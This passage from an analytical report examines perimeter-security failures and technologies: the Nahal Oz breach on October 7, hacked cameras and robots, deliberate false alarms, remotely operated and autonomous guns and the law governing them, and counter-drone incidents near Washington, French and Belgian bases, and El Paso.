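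Nahal Oz shows that even good detection can achieve little by itself. According to the military inquiry's timeline in Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*, a lookout reported the first group at 6:31 a.m., before it had breached the fence. By 6:42 the lookouts' commander had told all forces where the attackers and the Israeli units were. The inquiry praised the lookouts for their composure and for detailed radio reports that saved lives.

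But only one soldier was guarding the gate. The base had 162 soldiers that morning, about half the weekday number, and 81 of them were combat troops. The unit on standby to defend the base was a commander and three soldiers. Machine guns were locked in storage, and nobody had practiced for an attack on the base itself. More than 40 attackers broke through the last defenders at 7:08 a.m. The first naval commandos and counterterrorism police reached the base at about 1:30 p.m., seven hours after the lookout's report, and 53 soldiers died there.

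In JAEA's formula, the probabilities of detection and assessment at Nahal Oz were both close to 1 in those first minutes. Better cameras would not have changed the result, because the probability that enough responders would arrive in time was close to 0.

The lookouts' control room also depended on electricity to keep its doors locked. At about 11:00 a.m. the power failed and the locks released, according to the account the military gave several families. Israel Ziv, a retired general, told the BBC that by the time soldiers were relying on door locks, the wider system had "already failed".

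### What the inquiries concluded about technology

The military published its main inquiries in February 2025. They found that commanders had reduced the number of troops along the fence because they were too confident in it. The inquiries recommended combining the fence with enough surveillance, firepower and personnel, and warned that it would be of little use if any one of these were missing. Zitun reports that the inquiries also found no systematic effort to challenge the belief that troops could contain attacks at the fence.

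Other findings put less weight on technology. The inquiry into the Operations Directorate called the deployment of forces reasonable, given that commanders had never considered a large invasion realistic. A later expert committee named six causes, according to Israel National News. They included a mistaken view of Hamas, poor intelligence and a flawed organizational culture, but not reliance on technology. Rimer's opinion article *October 7 failure* blames the high command and its outdated ideas about security.

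These explanations are compatible. The barrier did not cause commanders to misjudge Hamas, but it gave them a reason to keep fewer soldiers at the border, so few were there to respond when Hamas attacked. Even twice as many might not have been enough. They would have slightly outnumbered the first wave, but they would have been spread along 40 miles, while the attackers chose where to cross.

Outsiders have had little chance to check the military's account. Walla's *בג"ץ* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Israel's High Court told the State Comptroller, the government's auditor, to stop four audits, including one of the defense of the Gaza border. The military is still investigating why it did not act on Hamas's invasion plan, which it had held for years. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that Roni Numa, the general leading the investigation, has criticized an exaggerated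 reliance on technology. He was referring to speech-to-text software that some officers had hoped would replace Arabic-speaking listeners, not to the barrier.

### Cameras and robots under someone else's control

An attacker who takes over a security system can use it as well as disable it. In March 2021, intruders gained access to live video from more than 150,000 cameras sold by the US company Verkada, some of them in psychiatric hospitals. Verkada shut the intruders out after the breach became known. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required the company to set up a proper security program.

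The customers' cameras worked normally throughout, so nothing on their screens would have revealed the breach. Such a flaw matters at a guarded site mainly because it lets an outsider learn where the cameras point and when the guards move. One company managed all the cameras centrally, so a single failure exposed thousands of customers.

Robots add the risk that an intruder could move the machine. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed flaws in robot dogs and humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree that let an attacker take full control of a robot and use it to infect others nearby. Unitree said that month that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers. These are general-purpose robots, and the disclosure did not involve an attack on a guarded site. But a flaw in one patrol robot would probably affect every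 identical robot in a fleet, so a site buying a fleet should find out how quickly the manufacturer delivers repairs.

### Alarms caused on purpose

Deception can also make a system raise false alarms. Someone who repeatedly causes alarms may teach guards to ignore them, or may send the response force to the wrong place. Bringing out an armed team can take little skill. A prankster in South Dakota did it by throwing a raccoon over a silo fence.

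Deliberate alarms also use up the guards' time. The 20-zone perimeter in the earlier example can have 40 false and nuisance alarms a day and still meet the NRC's goal. If its only response team spends ten minutes on each, the team is busy for 400 minutes, or 28 percent of the day. Another 40 deliberate alarms would raise that to 56 percent, so a real intrusion would more likely than not begin while the team was out.

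Before October 7, Hamas made unusual activity near the fence look ordinary. Ziv, a retired officer, told the BBC that Hamas operated in plain sight of the cameras for weeks to "normalise things". N12 reported that Hamas also tested ways of crossing and damaging the fence in those weeks, and that the military did not respond. The military's inquiries agree that Hamas deceived Israel for years, but the explanation of the activity near the cameras is Ziv's own interpretation. Soldiers also detected two breaches in the fence near Nahal Oz the night before the attack, but investigators think these probably had nothing to do with the invasion.

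People can fall for a deception they have predicted. In July 2022, according to Zitun, Brig. Gen. Yaron Finkelman concluded that Hamas could surprise Israel only if it disguised an attack as an exercise or if Israel mistook its preparations for fear of an Israeli strike. By October 2023, he commanded the southern front. In a 3:00 a.m. phone call on the day of the attack, he misread Hamas's preparations in both of these ways.

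Commanders were also focused on tunnels, which Hamas did not use in the assault. Herzi Halevi, then the military's chief of staff, spent part of the night worrying about tunnels, and his first question to the division commander after the attack began was about a tunnel, according to Channel 12 findings reported by Israel National News. The tunnels of the 2014 war had already shaped what commanders expected, so nobody needed to fake a tunnel alarm to mislead them.

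Guards are more likely to notice deliberate alarms if they look for patterns. At the NRC's limits, a zone has two false or nuisance alarms a day. If these came at random, the chance of four in a particular hour would be about two in a million. Wind and animals also cause clusters, so four alarms in an hour do not prove that someone is testing the fence, but in calm weather they deserve more attention than guards would give four separate callouts. The usual records can hide such a pattern, because if someone shakes a fence and walks away, guards may log a nuisance alarm and close the case, which makes the next alarm seem more routine.

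### Defenses and their limits

Combining different kinds of sensors makes recognition failures and spoofing harder to exploit. Software that looks for the shape of a walking person may miss a somersaulting Marine, but a radar that tracks anything moving toward the fence might still detect one. However, different sensors often share a power supply or communications link, so they can all fail together.

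If three sensors each miss 10 percent of intruders, and their misses are independent, only 0.1 percent of intruders will get past all three. But if the sensors report through a single link that is down 2 percent of the time, the share of intruders who go unreported rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1 percent, 21 times as high. This assumes the link fails by chance. An attacker who can choose when to cut it can go unreported no matter how many sensors there are, which is close to what Tirza described in Gaza.

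A control room can partly address this problem by requiring each device to report at regular intervals and prove its identity, so that silence or an impostor raises an alarm. These checks would not have helped much on October 7, when the lookouts could already see that their screens were dark. They also cannot show that a device is working properly. Y-12's routine tests confirmed only that devices were sending signals, so they missed a security feature that had failed. A camera under an attacker's control could pass the same check. Sites therefore still need the test crossings described earlier and a second route for messages.

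People who can act without the system are the most general defense, because they can respond to any of the four failures. At Nahal Oz, the lookouts' radio reports helped soldiers find the attackers. But people are a backup only if they are close enough, armed and trained for the emergency, and many of those at Nahal Oz were close but neither armed nor trained for it. They are also expensive, so a site that calculates the savings from automation should include the cost of the people it would need if the system failed.

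Exercises can show whether those people could cope, provided the organizers switch off the cameras and communications and have someone play a determined attacker. Langotsky, a former adviser on tunnel warfare, told N12 about proposing a similar exercise for the Gaza barrier, in which one person would think like Hamas and work out how to breach it. Langotsky did not think the military ever held the exercise.

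## Guns fired by remote control or by machine

Remotely operated guns like those on the Gaza barrier, some of which the attackers damaged, also guard nuclear material in the United States. In 2005, seven years before the protesters broke in, Y-12 became the first site in the US nuclear weapons complex to install them. American City & County's *Remote Weapons System Deployed At Oak Ridge Nuclear Plant*, which wrongly calls Y-12 a power plant, describes machine guns in hard cases that open like clam shells. An officer aims them with a joystick from up to a mile away. The mounts fit on poles or armored vehicles. Jerry Paul, then the second-ranking official at NNSA, called the guns "a force multiplier" and said they would not replace guards.

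Precision Remotes, a California company, invented the remotely controlled gun system used at Y-12, and Sandia adapted it and tested it against mock attackers. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Remotely controlled guns guarding Y-12 high-security sites*, the gun doesn't tire or flinch, and it sometimes shoots more accurately than the best human snipers. In many of Sandia's computer simulations, the guns delayed attackers and so gave human responders a better chance of stopping them. These claims come from the system's developers, who give no hit rates and no count of shots at the wrong person.

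### From alarm to shot

The design rules for these guns are public. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Safety Functions and Other Features of Remotely Operated Weapon Systems (ROWS)* (2008) is a voluntary standard that becomes binding when a contract or an official requirement adopts it. The writing group included staff from Y-12, Sandia, the NRC and a commercial reactor in Minnesota, and someone from Precision Remotes, whose product the standard covers.

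Under the standard, the gun fires only after a person has given three separate commands.

| Step | What the gun does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | May turn toward the alarm by itself, with its safeties on | Looks at the camera pictures |
| Enable | Becomes ready to accept the next command | Gives the first command |
| Arm | Releases its safeties and loads a round if the chamber is empty | Gives the second command |
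| Fire | Shoots | Gives the third command |

The main camera shows a wide area with the gun's point of aim marked on it, and the screen must show clearly when the gun is armed. Only one operator can control a gun at a time. An operator may line up several targets in advance, but must decide separately whether to fire at each one and must be able to stop firing.

Y-12 requires two people to operate a gun, while the standard makes a second person optional. Sandia National Laboratories presents the second person as a safety measure but does not say whether both people must agree to each shot or only to switching the gun on. A second person who only helps switch the gun on would not catch a mistake in identifying the person on screen.

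The three commands are meant to prevent accidental firing. At least one must travel through its own wired circuit, which cuts power close to the trigger, and no single fault may have the same effect as two of the three. The U.S. Department of Energy puts the chance that all three fail together at less than one in a million. That figure follows if each fails less than once in 100 times and the failures are independent (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If a shared fault, such as water in a cabinet, set off all three once in 10,000 times, the risk would be about a hundred times higher.

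If the gun loses power or its link to the operator, it must go into a safe state and stay there even after the connection returns. This keeps it from firing on a garbled signal, but the gun can't defend anything in that state, so the standard recommends backup power for important positions. A delay on the video link is also dangerous, because the person on the screen may already have moved or surrendered. Designers must make the system either treat too long a delay as a lost connection or cancel the late command.

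The gun must also accept physical stops that keep it from turning beyond the site's limits. An accident in South Africa ten months before the standard came out shows why such stops matter. On October 12, 2007, during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla in the Northern Cape, a twin-barreled 35-millimeter anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured more than ten others. A fire-control computer could aim the gun. An army spokesperson said soon afterwards that the computerized gun had jammed and then fired uncontrollably, and early press reports suggested a software fault. The military's inquiry later blamed a mechanical failure, reportedly a small sheared pin in the mechanism that turns the gun. According to some later accounts, the gun was also in manual mode at the time.

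The evidence that a robot killed its own side at Lohatla is poor, though people often cite the case that way. On either explanation, the gun fired toward people it should never have been able to point at. A physical stop that limits where the gun can point can prevent that, whether the cause is software, a broken pin or a careless operator.

None of these safeguards prevents a deliberate shot at the wrong person. If an operator mistakes a roofer for an attacker and gives all three commands, the gun will fire.

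The department has since announced that it will update the standard. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *PJS to Revise DOE STD-1047-2008*, the new version will reflect changes in technology and define what the department expects of those who buy and use the guns. The revision was still in progress in April 2024.

### The search for a first reactor site

Commercial reactor operators have been slower to adopt remote guns. Idaho National Laboratory's program for existing reactors, which also paid for part of the work on DMA, has tried for years to get the guns installed at one or more plants.

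*Physical Security Pathway* (Osborn, 2022) describes work with the NRC and three utilities, Xcel Energy, Entergy and Constellation. The plan was to introduce Sentry-II, a gun the US government already used, in four stages, starting at an unnamed pilot plant. Osborn expected the guns to allow a smaller response force and make the remaining guards more likely to survive an attack. The program's short-term goal was to let plants operate closer to the NRC minimum of ten armed responders. NNSA, by contrast, had presented the guns at Y-12 as an addition to the guard force.

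The target date has slipped. In April 2022, Osborn hoped to support an installation at one site within three years. *Physical Security Pathway* (Byrum, 2024) gave the same goal, again with three years to meet it. By then, the program had made computer models of gun positions at River Bend in Louisiana and Monticello in Minnesota, but the slides mention no installation at either plant.

A year later, *LWRS Program Physical Security Pathway Spring Review* (Pickrell, 2025) listed three topics for discussion: computer modeling, wireless links and the detection of threats in water. Remote guns were not among them. The omission doesn't show that the work has ended, but the program has not publicly reported a remote gun at a commercial reactor.

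Nuclear power plants still have an incentive to cut guards. Security makes up about 20 percent of their staffing, according to Byrum, who also lists rising labor costs and variable human performance among the industry's problems.

New rules could affect whether nuclear sites find remote guns worthwhile. In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed replacing many detailed security requirements with performance standards. The summary of its main provisions does not mention remote guns, but it says the rules would give more flexibility and allow for different technologies. The commission estimates that the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The public comment period closed on July 27.

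The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that the proposed changes would let plant owners dismiss their armed responders and rely on local police. Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, argues that police have competing duties and too little training for a terrorist attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says security would remain adequate.

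This could raise or lower demand for remote guns. A plant that still has to defeat attackers, but may choose how, has more reason to buy guns that let it employ fewer guards. If a plant may rely on the police instead, it would no longer be paying for the guards the guns were meant to replace, so it has less reason to buy them.

### South Korea's sentry gun

All the US designs require a person to fire the gun. It is disputed whether the same is true of South Korea's SGR-A1, a fixed gun that Samsung Techwin developed for the border with North Korea.

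StrategyPage's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008) reports that South Korea's military had earlier tested sensors and armed robots for a year as a replacement for guards along parts of the border. The military halted the plan because the sensors failed to detect people trying to cross. In July 2010, the army placed SGR-1 robots (another name for the same gun) at a guard post on the southern side of the Demilitarized Zone. They carried a machine gun and an automatic grenade launcher, according to Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010), which cites the Yonhap news agency.

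*The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) gives the fullest account of the gun and the dispute. The gun's cameras and heat and motion detectors can spot a person up to two miles away by day and one mile by night. It can call out a warning and recognize signs of surrender, such as dropping a weapon and raising both hands. Its machine gun has a range of up to 800 meters.

The conflicting claims come from different places.

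| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| A person must turn a key before pressing the fire button | Samsung Techwin, 2007 |
| The robots can watch automatically but cannot fire automatically | A Samsung Techwin spokesperson, 2010 |
| The robots can detect, warn and provide suppressive fire | South Korean army officials, 2010 |
| The gun can select a target and fire by itself | A university report for the US Office of Naval Research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several news outlets |

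The army's statement fits either design, because it leaves open whether a person or the machine fires the gun. Computerworld's *South Korea deploys robots armed with machine guns at DMZ border* describes a person in control throughout: the gun sends an alarm to a command center, and an operator then uses its video and sound. Human Rights Watch (2012) also states, in a photo caption, that the gun fires if a person gives the command, even though the group campaigns against autonomous weapons.

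People who believe the gun had an automatic mode often cite Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team and said in 2007 that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot." Velez-Green takes "should" to imply that the robot could make the decision, but an engineer explaining why a gun had no automatic mode might have used the same words. Velez-Green concedes that outsiders can't be sure, and adds that Samsung and South Korea could not admit to such a mode if it existed. If so, their denials can't settle the question.

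Velez-Green also defends automatic fire at this border. A single operator may be unable to follow several groups of attackers at once, and a sniper may escape while the operator decides whether to fire. Automatic fire would make an invasion less likely to succeed and therefore less likely to happen. Velez-Green accepts that a supervisor would probably be too late to save the first person shot by mistake, but argues that the supervisor could prevent a massacre by switching the gun off.

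This defense assumes that the Demilitarized Zone contains no civilians, so anyone in range is probably a combatant. According to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to treat every person there as an enemy. The four crossings between 2020 and 2022 are evidence against the assumption. None of the four men was attacking anyone, and a gun that fired at everyone in the zone might have killed any who came within range. Such crossings are rare, but so are invasions, and in peacetime the gun might fire only at people who are not attacking.

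### The law on guns and guards

American courts dealt with guns that fire by themselves long before such guns contained computers. In Katko v. Briney (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court considered a shotgun that Edward and Bertha Briney had wired to a bedroom door in an empty farmhouse after years of break-ins. Marvin Katko had come to take old bottles and jars, and when he opened the door, the gun badly wounded his leg. The court upheld a jury's award of $30,000 to Katko.

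The court reasoned that an owner may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure someone to protect property unless the intruder also threatens someone's life, and that an owner may not do with a device what would be unlawful in person. The Brineys could not lawfully have shot Katko for taking jars, so they could not lawfully use a trap to shoot him.

This leaves open what would happen if the intruder had been dangerous. The trial judge had told the jury that a trap might be justified against someone committing a violent felony or endangering life. Three years later, in People v. Ceballos, California's Supreme Court took a stricter view in a criminal case about a trap gun that had shot a teenager in the face. The court held that a trap is not excused just because its owner could lawfully have fired if present. It reasoned that deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion", whereas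 a person on the spot may realize that there is no need to shoot.

A classifier can detect more about an intruder than a wire on a door can, but it would still have to determine whether the person threatens a life. A guard makes that decision when firing a gun remotely, so the usual rules for guards should apply. Those rules depend heavily on what the guard is protecting.

| Who is guarding | When deadly force is allowed |
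|---|---|
| Energy Department guards at a weapons plant | To protect life, and as a last resort to stop the theft, sabotage or unauthorized control of a nuclear weapon or of larger quantities of bomb material |
| Guards at a commercial reactor | To protect themselves or others, and in any other circumstances that state or federal law allows |
| Guards at an ordinary business | Mainly to protect life, with details that vary by state |

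Energy Department guards must also give a warning before firing if feasible, and they may not fire warning shots. Guards at a commercial reactor don't gain the same power just because the plant holds nuclear fuel. But in 2005 Congress allowed the NRC to authorize some licensees' guards to have machine guns despite state bans, and the commission issued detailed rules in 2023. A plant that wanted a remotely operated machine gun would probably need this authorization.

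An AI data center falls under the last row. Stolen model weights could do great harm, but they are still property. In most states, a private guard could not lawfully shoot a thief to stop the copying, whether in person or by remote control, unless the thief also threatened someone's life.

The wider power at weapons plants makes identification more important. An officer watching the Y-12 protesters through a gun camera might in good faith have taken their hammering for sabotage. The regulation would then have allowed deadly force if nothing less could stop it.

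Military bases come under a different rule, Pentagon Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. A supervised weapon may skip this review if it protects a staffed installation against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for operators to handle one at a time. This exception covers only "materiel targets", such as incoming missiles or drones.

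A machine gun at a missile base that automatically selected people as targets would therefore need the senior review, even with a supervisor watching, but a remotely operated gun would not if a person selected each target. The directive applies only to the Defense Department, so it covers the missile fields but not Y-12, commercial reactors or private data centers.

No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. UN talks in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026, with a pledge to develop rules within two years, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)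 describes the effort as having "run aground".

Even a strong treaty might change little at these sites. The talks concern weapons with little or no human oversight, so they don't cover a gun whose operator makes every decision. They also take place under a convention on weapons in armed conflict, so domestic law would still govern a guard who shoots a trespasser in Tennessee.

### Time to look

The best argument for a remote gun is that its operator can safely wait before firing. A guard facing an armed intruder at close range may have to shoot first to survive, but an operator in a control room is not in that danger. Steve Scott, who managed the work at Sandia, argues that less stress leads to better decisions.

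Waiting before firing is valuable because most people who turn up in the wrong place are harmless. In an invented example, one in every 1,000 people whom the cameras show near a fence is an attacker, and the operator recognizes 99 percent of attackers but also mistakes 1 percent of harmless people for attackers. Among 1,000 people, the operator would flag about ten harmless people and one attacker, so only about one in 11 of those flagged would be an attacker. An automatic gun with the same error rates that fired on first recognition would kill about ten harmless people for every attacker. If the operator had time for a second look that cleared nine in ten of the mistakes and still recognized every attacker, the chance that a flagged person was an attacker would rise to about one in two. That is still far too low to justify shooting without a warning or some further sign of danger.

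Remote guns also shorten response time. The site in the first invented example interrupted about 65 percent of intruders, with responders arriving in time in 80 percent of cases. If a gun already in place raised that 80 percent to 98 percent, the site would interrupt 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.98, or about 79 percent, of intruders. The gain disappears if the operator uses all the time saved to shoot sooner instead of looking longer before firing.

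However, the operator has less information than a guard at the fence. A camera shows only what it points at, often without sound. A guard may hear a colleague shout, smell paint or notice a maintenance truck parked around the corner. The wide camera view in the department's standard helps the operator aim and see the surroundings, but it can't provide all of these cues. A site could partly make up for this with loudspeakers, microphones and an up-to-date list of who is working outside.

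Controlling several guns from one room also makes the site depend on very few people. *Dynamic Force-on-Force Modeling Research* (St Germain, Yadav and colleagues, 2020) simulated a plant where guards could leave their posts for bathroom breaks without waiting for a replacement. Guards were not ready in 39 of 560 simulated attacks, or 7 percent.

A similar absence in a control room could put several guns out of use at once. If four guards each hold a separate post and each is away 5 percent of the time at random, all four posts are empty at once only about six times in a million. If two people run four guns from one room, both must be present, and each is away just as often, all four guns are unavailable almost 10 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²). Relief staff would solve the problem but would reduce the savings.

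### Armed robots in Britain

British critics worry more about what might follow today's remote guns than about the guns themselves. According to a press report reposted by iSideWith, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which runs sites such as Sellafield and Dounreay, offered £1.5 million for initial designs of a robotic guard force. Its drones would carry paint bombs and smoke guns, and one aim was to reduce the number of armed police. The Civil Nuclear Constabulary, the armed police force that guards Britain's civil nuclear sites, employed nearly 1,600 people and cost £130 million in 2022/23. At that rate, £1.5 million would have paid for about 18 of them for a year. The authority could decide after the design stage whether to buy anything.

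Nuclear Free Local Authorities, a group of British and Irish councils, accepts robots for work in radioactive areas but objects to arming them (*Spot to Robocop*). It says the government had told the constabulary that guards nuclear sites to send some officers to coastal gas plants from April 2025. If this leaves fewer officers at nuclear sites, the group argues, there may be pressure to replace them with robots, which could in time become armed and autonomous. It also cites a US military test in Saudi Arabia of a robot dog carrying an AI-equipped gun turret.

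The group itself calls this future unlikely, and no British site is known to have armed a robot. Rob Coan, site manager at Winfrith, a former reactor research site in Dorset, told Public Sector Executive that a trial of new security technology aimed to improve "security capabilities", and he did not mention weapons. But the concern about staffing is reasonable, because the American reactor program also expects remote guns to reduce the number of guards. With fewer guards nearby, managers have more reason to let a gun fire on its own when its operator is busy or cut off.

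How easily they could do so depends on the design. StrategyPage (2020) reports that the maker of the Super aEgis II, another South Korean gun, can change most of the gun's safety features at a customer's request, so that software detects a target and fires. It is unclear whether the gun has ever shot anyone in that mode. TribLive's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* reports that experts thought an operator might alter the SGR-A1 similarly, although Samsung insisted that a person in a bunker must decide whether to fire.

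The American standard already lets a sensor turn the gun toward an alarm without an operator's approval, as long as the safeties are on. An automatic version would need software to give the three remaining commands. The separate wired circuit makes this harder, because someone would probably have to change the hardware as well as the software. A buyer who wants a person to control firing should therefore require that the operator's own switch close that circuit, and have inspectors check the wiring after every upgrade.

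## Defenses against drones

A drone can fly over the fence sensors, cleared strips and locked gates that slow an intruder on foot. It may carry explosives or only a hobbyist's camera. Counter-drone systems follow the same sequence as the rest of a guarded perimeter, but their operators have seconds to act, rather than the minutes that guards have. They also work in airspace that airliners and medical helicopters use.

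### Seconds to decide

A counter-drone system has to detect, track, identify and then stop an object. Radar detects the radio energy a drone reflects, but a small drone reflects about as much as a bird. Radio receivers detect signals between the drone and its pilot and can sometimes locate the pilot, but a drone on a programmed route may send no signals. Cameras show a shape, and microphones pick up propeller noise at short range. Tracking software then links the detections into a path, much as DMA does with people on the ground.

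Suppose a radar detects a drone two kilometers away, flying toward the site at 20 meters a second (45 miles an hour), and the operator wants to stop it one kilometer from the site. The drone takes 50 seconds to reach that point. An interceptor that flies at 300 kilometers an hour, the top speed EDR Magazine (2026) gives for one new model, needs 12 seconds to get there. That leaves 38 seconds to track the object, identify it and decide whether to intercept it. If the drone flies at 50 meters a second, roughly the speed of the propeller-driven attack drones that Russia uses against Ukraine, only eight seconds are left. An operator who takes a minute to check an alarm would be too late in both cases.

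### Why identification is hardest

A single camera cannot measure distance. A drone half a meter wide at 500 meters looks as wide as an airliner with a 35-meter wingspan at 35 kilometers. If the airliner crosses the view at 250 meters a second, it also seems to move as fast as the drone would at 3.6 meters a second. A plane flying straight toward the camera with its landing lights on seems to hover, and so does a bright star. Radar can rule out the star and the distant plane because it measures distance, but a bird or a balloon may be as far away as a drone and about the same size.

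In late 2024, thousands of people in New Jersey and nearby states reported mysterious drones. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips in a few weeks, and about 100 of them produced leads. In a joint statement that December, the FBI and three other federal bodies attributed the sightings to lawful drones, planes, helicopters and stars.

Even when the object is a drone, it is usually harmless. *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) cites a Homeland Security estimate that the United States has more than 1.7 million registered drones. The security operator therefore also has to work out who is flying the drone and why, which a picture can't show. US rules require most drones to broadcast an identity signal, but an attacker can ignore the rules. A missing signal is also weak evidence of an attack, because birds, balloons and stars don't send one either.

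The number of reports also depends on how hard people look for drones. The head of US Northern Command has estimated that there are one or two drone incursions a day at military installations but could not say whether the problem was growing or more systems were detecting it, according to the head of a company quoted in *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026).

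### Unproven drones at two nuclear bases

On the evening of December 4, 2025, staff at Île Longue in Brittany, the home port of France's four nuclear-armed submarines, responded to reports of drones overhead. Defense Minister Catherine Vautrin confirmed that troops had intercepted an overflight, according to AP (2025), but did not explain how. The press reported five drones.

AFP's *France probes mystery drone flight over nuclear sub base* (2025) reports that the military used jammers against "suspected" drones at the Île Longue submarine base, shot none down and identified no pilots. The Rennes prosecutor, Frédéric Teillet, opened an inquiry to establish whether the objects were drones at all. Investigators would also try to determine whether people had seen several drones or the same one several times, according to a statement quoted in the forum thread *Drones reported over Île Longue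 submarine base, France*. Teillet's office made no link to foreign interference.

The minister seems to have used "intercepted" to mean that marines aimed a jammer at something in the sky. The overflight remains unproven because nobody has found wreckage or a pilot.

Kleine-Brogel, a Belgian air base widely believed to store US nuclear bombs, had similar reports around the start of November 2025. Defense Minister Theo Francken described drones over the base on several nights, some large and flying high, and suspected espionage. He said that a jammer had not worked and that a helicopter and police vehicles had followed one object for several kilometers before losing it. No wreckage or pilot appears to have been found, so the presence of drones is also unproven here.

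A jammer's lack of effect on an object is poor evidence of whether it is a drone, because a drone built to resist jamming and a distant airliner would both keep flying. Sending up a helicopter can add to the confusion, because people on the ground may report its lights as another drone.

Neither case shows that the witnesses were wrong. A real spy drone could easily leave no trace, and a base that dismissed every unproven report would miss it. Better records would help more than additional jamming. Two cameras some distance apart can locate an object, and investigators can compare a saved radar track with that night's known flights.

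### What else a defense can hit

Every way of stopping a drone can affect someone other than its pilot.

| Method | How it stops the drone | Who else it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns out the control link or satellite navigation | Other radio users, and people below a drone that loses control |
| Net | Tangles the propellers, or carries the drone away | People below, if the drone falls |
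| High-powered microwaves | Disrupt or damage its electronics | Owners of other electronics in the beam |
| Laser | Heats a part until it fails | Pilots beyond the target, and people below |
| Interceptor drone | Rams it | People below two falling machines |
| Gun | Breaks it apart | Anyone where the shots or the wreckage land |

The effect of jamming, which appears to be the gentlest defense against drones, depends on how the manufacturer programmed the drone. A jammed drone may hover, land, fly home or drift away, and one that steers by camera may continue on its course.

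Most of the other methods bring the drone down. Without air resistance, a drone that fell 100 meters would hit the ground at 44 meters a second, or about 100 miles an hour. Air resistance would slow it somewhat, but it could still kill someone. That risk may be acceptable over an empty missile field, but it is much harder to justify over cities, where about three quarters of the world's BSL-4 laboratories are.

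### False collision warnings near Washington

Counter-drone equipment can endanger aircraft without firing anything. Airliners carry a collision warning system called TCAS, which sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate their distance. If another plane gets too close, TCAS issues an instruction to climb or descend, which pilots are trained to follow at once.

In the first week of March 2025, the collision-avoidance system TCAS gave pilots near Reagan National Airport ten instructions to avoid aircraft that were not there. Three flights broke off their landings, according to a letter from House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025). The crew of one flight, at about 1,200 feet, reported "something diving straight onto us", according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025). A midair collision near the same airport had killed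 67 people just over a month earlier.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is responsible for the safety of US airspace, analyzed the radio signals and traced the false alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the system for certain frequencies, with filters to protect neighboring ones. It concluded that the Secret Service had gone outside those limits and had switched the system on without giving notice.

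At a hearing described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns*, Senator Ted Cruz blamed the March 1 alerts on tests by the Secret Service and the Navy in the band that TCAS uses, and said the FAA had warned both against using it. The acting head of the FAA, Chris Rocheleau, confirmed this account. Who switched on the equipment is less certain than what it did, because the Secret Service told FLYING that it had tested no drone systems in the Washington area that day. That denial covers only tests on that day, so the agency may still have used the equipment on another day or for another purpose.

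The operators probably saw nothing wrong on their own screens, because the interference affected cockpits some distance away. So a site near an airport can't rely on its own staff to notice interference. The aviation authority needs to check the equipment beforehand, and air traffic controllers need a way to get it switched off immediately.

### A laser and a balloon at El Paso

In early February 2026, the Pentagon let Customs and Border Protection use a high-energy anti-drone laser near Fort Bliss, an Army base at El Paso, Texas, before the FAA had completed a safety review. Late on February 10, the FAA announced a ten-day closure of the airspace over the city, but lifted it after about eight hours. *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the White House had intervened. Airlines canceled 14 flights, and some medical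 evacuation flights had to change course (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

Officials disagree about the target. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the military and the FAA had stopped a Mexican drug cartel's drone. But NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) cites a US official who said that CBP had shot down what it thought was a cartel drone and that the object now appeared to be a mylar party balloon. One of two sources in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) also called it a balloon. Funk and Toropin report that the laser hit nothing. A balloon is the best-supported explanation, but the sources for it are unnamed and the government has not confirmed it.

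The FAA and the Pentagon also disagreed about whether the laser needed the FAA's approval, according to a request for an investigation from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth (2026). The FAA said it had to close the airspace because the Pentagon had not supplied the data it needed for a risk assessment. Mark Ditlevson, a nominee for a senior Pentagon post, said that the two agencies had coordinated for 14 months and that the law did not require the FAA's approval. Duckworth replied that the same law requires both agencies to assess the risk to airspace before anyone uses the weapon. Requiring a joint assessment is not the same as requiring the FAA's approval, so Ditlevson may be correct about approval, but the Pentagon may still have broken the law if the assessment was not done first.

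Duffy denied that poor communication had caused the trouble, but FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a closed briefing that the operation "was not well coordinated". Internal emails that The New York Times reviewed fit Bedford's account better. According to the encyclopedia article *2026 Texas and New Mexico airspace closures*, an FAA lawyer had repeatedly warned the Pentagon and CBP that the FAA would close the airspace unless they stopped the uncoordinated tests.

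No one has reported any injury or damage from the laser. The disruption came from the closure, which the FAA ordered because it could not tell how dangerous the beam was to aircraft.

### The government's own drone

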